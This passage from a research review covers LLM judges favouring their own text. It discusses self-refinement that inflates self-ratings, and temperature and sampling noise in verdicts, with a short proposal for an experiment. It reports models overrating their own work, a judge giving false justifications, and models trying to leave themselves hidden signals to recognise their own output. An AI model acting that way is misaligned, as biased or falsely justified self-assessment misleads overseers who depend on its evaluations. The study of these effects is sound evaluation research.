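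Without the hint, this text was off-policy, but each step was plausible enough that the model didn't reject it. Low perplexity may matter here more because it avoids suspicion than because it creates trust. G. and Lindsey found that unexpected tokens make a model less certain about what comes next, which suggests how an odd sentence might interrupt the reasoning, but Macar and colleagues didn't measure that.

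### When a model revises its own work

Some systems have a model criticise its answer, rewrite it, and repeat the process. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested this "self-refinement" on translation, maths and a writing task that required certain words. In each round, the system kept the new version only if the model rated it higher than the old one.

The clearest results come from Yoruba-to-English translations. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The researchers subtracted a human rater's score from the model's, so a positive difference means the model overrated its own work. The rater scored 50 translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth.

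| Model | Overrating before revision (points) | Overrating after ten rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement. In one example, GPT-4 and the human rater both gave GPT-4's first translation −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 rated its translation as perfect, while the human rater still gave it −11. GPT-4 had changed "he added" to "he elaborated" and "rats without diabetes" to "non-diabetic rats", but the meaning was still wrong.

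Part of this increase comes from the procedure. If a system keeps a revision only when its rating rises, the kept version's rating can't fall, even if the ratings are mostly noise. Suppose the correct rating for every version is −12, and the model gives each one −15, −12 or −9 at random. The first version's rating averages −12. After ten revisions, the kept version's rating averages about −9, so the model overrates its work by about 3 points without favouring its own text.

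Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model generated several translations and chose the one it rated highest. Llama 2 7B's overrating rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. GPT-4 already overrated its first translations by 8 points, which selection can't explain, but a model that misses errors in Yoruba would overrate anyone's translation.

In a more direct test of familiarity, the researchers had another system translate 100 sentences, then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase the translations in their own words. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but all three models rated the paraphrases more generously, relative to measured quality, than the originals. This result is equally consistent with a preference for predictable text and a preference for the model's own style. The researchers measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic score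 that compares a translation with a human one, so it may have penalised some paraphrases just for using different words.

Self-refinement did make the texts more fluent and understandable, according to another automatic metric. A model may therefore correctly rate its revision as more readable while wrongly rating the translation as more accurate.

With better feedback, the translations by all three models improved steadily. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with a correct one. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. In the example about the rats, the human rater's score for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and −1 after two.

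GPT-4 could therefore produce a much better translation once it was told where the errors were. But InstructScore had access to the correct translation and GPT-4 didn't, so the improvement may come entirely from more accurate feedback. To test whether the source of the feedback also matters, researchers could give a model the same accurate feedback twice, once presented as its own criticism and once as a message from a user.

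## When does randomness in sampling decide whether the preference matters?

Most experiments on self-preference report averages over many verdicts. But someone who runs a judge once gets a single verdict, which a second run on the same two answers may reverse. A mild preference for familiar text decides some verdicts but not others, depending on how close the answers are and how much chance affects the result.

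### Three sources of variation

The model that writes an answer samples its tokens at random, so a second attempt may be better or worse. The judge also samples its reasoning and its verdict at random. Even at temperature 0, when neither model samples, small numerical differences in the computation can change the output.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compares the first two sources of randomness by repeating one step while holding the other fixed. Redrawing the answers caused 1.6 times as much variance in the scores as rerunning the judges for Claude, 2.0 times as much for Gemini and 3.1 times as much for GPT-5.5 Thinking. But a panel of three models judged the answers, which averages out some of the judges' noise, so a single judge would probably account for a larger share of the variance. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide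 classifiers* (2026), one model call words a description and a second call judges it. The wording accounted for 61% of the variance from these two steps and the judge for 39%.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused unsafe requests consistently. It kept its main judge at temperature 0, so nearly all the variation came from the models being judged. The average flip rate, which measures how often the outcome changed between runs, was 7.8% when these models wrote at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

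### Differences that remain at temperature 0

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A server usually processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

Such rounding errors are tiny and usually harmless, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of when they matter. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding error can reverse the order, so a program that always takes the most probable token writes "butter" instead. The rest of the text may then differ too.

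Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much the answers of five models varied when each of eight multiple-choice tasks was run ten times at temperature 0. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college maths questions. It answered 88 correctly at least once but only 44 every time. On a set of logic puzzles, its answers were the same in all ten runs for 99.6% of the puzzles.

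Longer replies were less stable, probably because they contain more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. The variation disappeared when Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own computers without the usual speed optimisations. It therefore seems to come from how companies run the models, and its size may have changed since 2024.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges also changed their votes between runs at temperature 0 when comparing the safety of two texts. A rounding error can change a vote only if the judge rates the two choices almost equally, so a changed vote may just mean that the texts are about equally safe.

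### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of trials that disagreed with the most common verdict on a question, averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Both judges exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions (28%). The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

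The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If 86% of runs favour one answer and 14% the other, two runs disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, of the time. But Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and flips should be rarer when one answer is clearly better.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the flip rate includes the effect of order. A judge that always picks the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even with no randomness in its sampling. At temperature 0, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences, but if this test also shuffled the order, position bias could explain many of them, including those on one question with a flip rate of 50%.

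The experiment may even contain some self-preference. In every pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer and GPT-4o wrote the other. When GPT-4o-mini judged the pairs, it favoured "response A" on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, self-preference could explain most of the result, because shuffling the order gives neither model an advantage from position.

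*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) varied the judge's temperature from 0.01 to 3 and repeated each judgment ten times. The table shows the results for pairs of answers that people had also judged. "Same verdict" is the share of successive runs that agreed.

| Judge | Temperature | Agreed with people (%) | Same verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 0.01 | 61 | 98 |
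| | 1 | 62 | 96 |
| | 3 | 59 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reason first | 0.01 | 59 | 94 |
| | 1 | 59 | 90 |
| | 3 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemma-3-27B, verdict only | 0.01 | 59 | 100 |
| | 1 | 59 | 99 |
| | 3 | 58 | 93 |
| Gemma-3-27B, reason first | 0.01 | 56 | 99 |
| | 1 | 56 | 96 |
| | 3 | 55 | 86 |

A higher temperature made the verdicts less repeatable but hardly changed how often they matched human ones. Agreement fell most for Qwen at temperature 3, where 37% of its replies contained no readable verdict. Temperature affects scores similarly. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of a judge's repeated scores for one reply grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but its average scores ranked the replies equally well.

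Some inconsistency in a model's verdicts has little to do with sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, on hard questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.38 on a measure of conflicting verdicts about the same pair at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

Noise matters most when a single verdict has consequences, as in a safety test that a model must pass before release. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program doesn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1 applies. On borderline items, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed on whether the model had passed. Temperature 0 reduced the disagreement, but verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when the judge could use only its most probable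 token.

Users of some newer models can't lower the temperature. Tamba reports this for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports it for GPT-5. GPT-5's success rate still stayed close to 96% in three runs of that study's programming task.

### A small preference in close and one-sided comparisons

The logistic formula from *Beyond the Surface* can provide a simple model of when a preference for familiar text changes a verdict. The judge picks its own text with probability σ(d + b), where d is how much better that text is and b is a bonus for familiarity. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real judge.

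When b is 0.4, the bonus raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 if the two texts are equally good (d = 0), but only from 0.95 to 0.97 if the judge's own text is much better (d = 3).

At another temperature T, the probability becomes σ((d + b)/T). The table shows how the same bonus works at temperatures 1, 0.1 and 0.

| Quality gap d | T = 1, no bonus | T = 1, with bonus | T = 0.1, no bonus | T = 0.1, with bonus | T = 0, no bonus | T = 0, with bonus |
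|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Other | Other |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Other | Own |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Tie | Own |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Own | Own |

At temperature 0, the bonus reverses the verdict whenever the judge's own text is worse by less than the bonus (−b < d < 0). It also breaks exact ties, and otherwise has no effect.

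The bonus's overall effect therefore depends on how many comparisons are close. If quality gaps are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the bonus makes the judge pick its own text more often, by about 8 percentage points at temperature 1 and 10 at temperature 0. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the increase is about 10 points at temperature 1 but 40 at temperature 0. A low temperature makes a judge more repeatable, but it can also make a small bias affect the results much more when most answers are close in quality.

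### What repeated runs can remove

When two texts are equally good, a judge at temperature 1 with a bonus of 0.4 for its own text picks that text 60% of the time. The standard error of the observed rate is about 15 percentage points after 10 runs, 5 after 100 and 1.5 after 1,000. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't reduce the judge's preference for its own text.

Taking a majority vote makes the bias worse. The judge's own text would win 75% of majority votes over 11 runs, 93% over 51 and 98% over 101, so voting works much like lowering the temperature. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. That shows how many runs are needed for a stable verdict, but a biased judge can still be wrong after that many runs.

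Researchers need about 194 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that an unbiased judge would pick each text exactly half the time. If researchers must also measure that rate, for example with an equally good text by another author, they need about 388 runs for each rate. For the shift from 95% to 97% when d = 3, they need about 2,600 for each. The 50 trials in Yagubyan's study would detect a ten-point shift on a single question only about a quarter of the time.

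Running one pair of texts hundreds of times gives researchers information only about that pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", which comes from drawing different answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Only adding more questions reduces data noise. If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, researchers can avoid most of its sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts directly.

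*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between noise and bias in real scores. Five models answered 80 questions ten times each and also judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2, random variation between answers to the same question added 0.076 to the variance of a single score, and differences in how generous the judges were added 0.339. Averaging over 80 questions cuts the first figure to about 0.001, but with a single judge the second stays at 0.339, because that judge is equally generous or strict on every question. For all five models, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the overall score when one judge scored one answer per question.

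Most of this variance is in how generously the judges score, not in self-preference. Zhu and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own ranking, although the other four judges put it last. They link this to self-preference, but Qwen gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* provides better evidence that self-preference is more than noise. It found that 17 of 20 judges were biased for or against themselves by more than sampling alone could produce.

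### Single draws that change the answer

When a judge reasons before it answers, one randomly sampled token early in the reasoning may settle the verdict. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such "forking tokens" in GPT-3.5's answers. They generated an answer by always taking the most probable token, then went back to each position and tried every token with a probability of at least 5%. From each of these, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers.

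One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Once the model wrote "Mia", almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a maths problem, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the most likely answer from $3,528 to $504.

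The first example also shows a limit of the simple model above, in which temperature 0 always gives the more probable verdict. Taking the most probable token at each step led to Mia Sara, although random sampling would have produced Robin Tunney more often. The most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most probable conclusion, so a judge that reasons at temperature 0 can give a verdict it would rarely give at temperature 1.

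At least one abrupt change appeared in 27% to 43% of the maths and knowledge questions. For simpler tasks, the share ranged from 0% for questions about coin flips to 63% for questions that asked the model to join the last letters of four names. But with only 30 continuations for each alternative, random variation can be mistaken for an abrupt change.

*Forking Fast*, a follow-up by Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), used 200 continuations for each alternative, with two models of 8 billion parameters. Most of the smaller fluctuations were sampling noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of continuations. Apart from this noise, the likely answer hardly changed for long stretches, then jumped sharply at a few points. This fits the finding in *Thought Branches* that some sentences affect a model's decision far more than others.

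Neither study of forking tokens tested judges. If a judge's reasoning forks in the same way, a bonus for familiar text would matter mainly at the few tokens where the judge is almost equally likely to praise either answer. After such a token, the judge might justify its choice, as GPT-4 did when it gave false factors for prime numbers.

### A copy that differs only in its random draws

Randomness also limits self-recognition. Two copies of a model have the same style and differ only in the tokens they happen to draw. If both see the same text, they assign the same probabilities to every next token, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A model therefore can't use perplexity or style to work out which copy it is.

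A game based on the mirror test for animals measures how models perform as they approach this limit. In each turn, the model writes one token and then sees it next to a token from another source. The labels "Source 1" and "Source 2" stay the same, and the model has up to 20 turns to say which source it is. The conversation keeps no separate record of what the model wrote. One good strategy is to write something odd and look for it in the next turn.

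With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfect when the other tokens came from lists that various models had produced outside the game. It also did well against tokens from its own earlier games, because these were in random order and so didn't follow from one another as its current ones did. But it did no better than chance when the other source repeated Opus's tokens before continuing in the same style, or was a second copy of Opus playing the same game.

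GPT-5.4 and Opus could both have left themselves a signal in some versions of the game, but neither did so reliably and then used it. GPT-5.4 used odd tokens, such as "zxqv9", more than 70% of the time, but it failed to recognise them afterwards and did no better than chance. Opus mostly relied on style and on how well each word fitted the ones before it.

When a judge compares two of its own answers to the same question, recognising both as its own should give it little reason to favour either one. But random sampling may still make one answer more predictable than the other.

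### Can a model tell its own temperature?

The program applies the temperature setting after the model has calculated its scores, so the model doesn't receive its temperature as an input. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini models whether their temperature was high or low. In their examples, Gemini Pro 1.0 answered a direct question correctly at a low temperature but not at a high one. They also had the model first write a short sentence about elephants and base its answer on that sentence.

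They count a correct report as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affects the report through the text. They weren't trying to measure how often such reports are correct.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply that this is like learning you have a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could read just as well. They had four GPT and Gemini models write sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than other models did.

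*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes from this dispute that the models relied on clues in the text that any observer could use. For example, a model uses its most probable tokens more often at a low temperature, so their frequency in a long text reveals the temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) uses one model's probabilities to estimate the temperature at which another model wrote a text. For most models the estimates were close, except at very low and very high temperatures.

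As with authorship, a text can contain information that a model doesn't use when it answers questions about itself. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the models that Song and colleagues tested, because a single sentence has too few tokens to give much evidence about temperature.

### An experiment on writing temperature

Text that a model writes at a low temperature is more predictable to that model. If perplexity causes self-preference, a judge should favour its own low-temperature text more strongly than its own high-temperature text of the same quality. No published study appears to have tested this by varying the writer's temperature and measuring the judge's self-preference or self-recognition.

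The closest experiments each cover only part of this question. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity and self-preference in existing answers without varying the temperature. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature but measured the scores of search systems. Li and colleagues varied the judge's temperature but didn't study its biases.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that answers sampled at a higher temperature scored slightly better on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to general instructions. If the judge simply preferred predictable text, they should have scored worse. But the result doesn't show how predictable the answers were to the judge, and the higher temperature may have improved their content.

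A direct test could follow the rewording experiment described earlier, but vary the writing temperature instead of the wording. The judge and a rival model would answer the same questions at several temperatures, and researchers would keep only pairs of correct answers that human raters considered equally good.

The most useful pairs would compare the judge's own high-temperature answers with the rival's low-temperature answers. The rival's answers could then be more predictable to the judge than its own, as q's text was to p in the three-token example. If perplexity drives the preference, the judge should favour the rival's answers. If the judge responds to its own style or recognises its own writing, it should still favour its own answers, unless the high temperature has made its writing hard to recognise.

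To rule out that last possibility, the researchers could also compare two answers that the judge wrote at the same temperature. The answers would then differ only in their random draws. If the judge still favoured the more predictable of two equally good answers, recognition of the author couldn't explain the preference.

One verdict on each of about 390 pairs per condition would be enough to detect a ten-point shift, and using verdict probabilities would reduce that number. The hardest part would be matching quality. High temperatures produce more errors, so the answers that pass the raters' check may be the ones most like low-temperature text. The researchers would therefore need to check that the difference in perplexity they wanted to test remained after they removed the poor answers.
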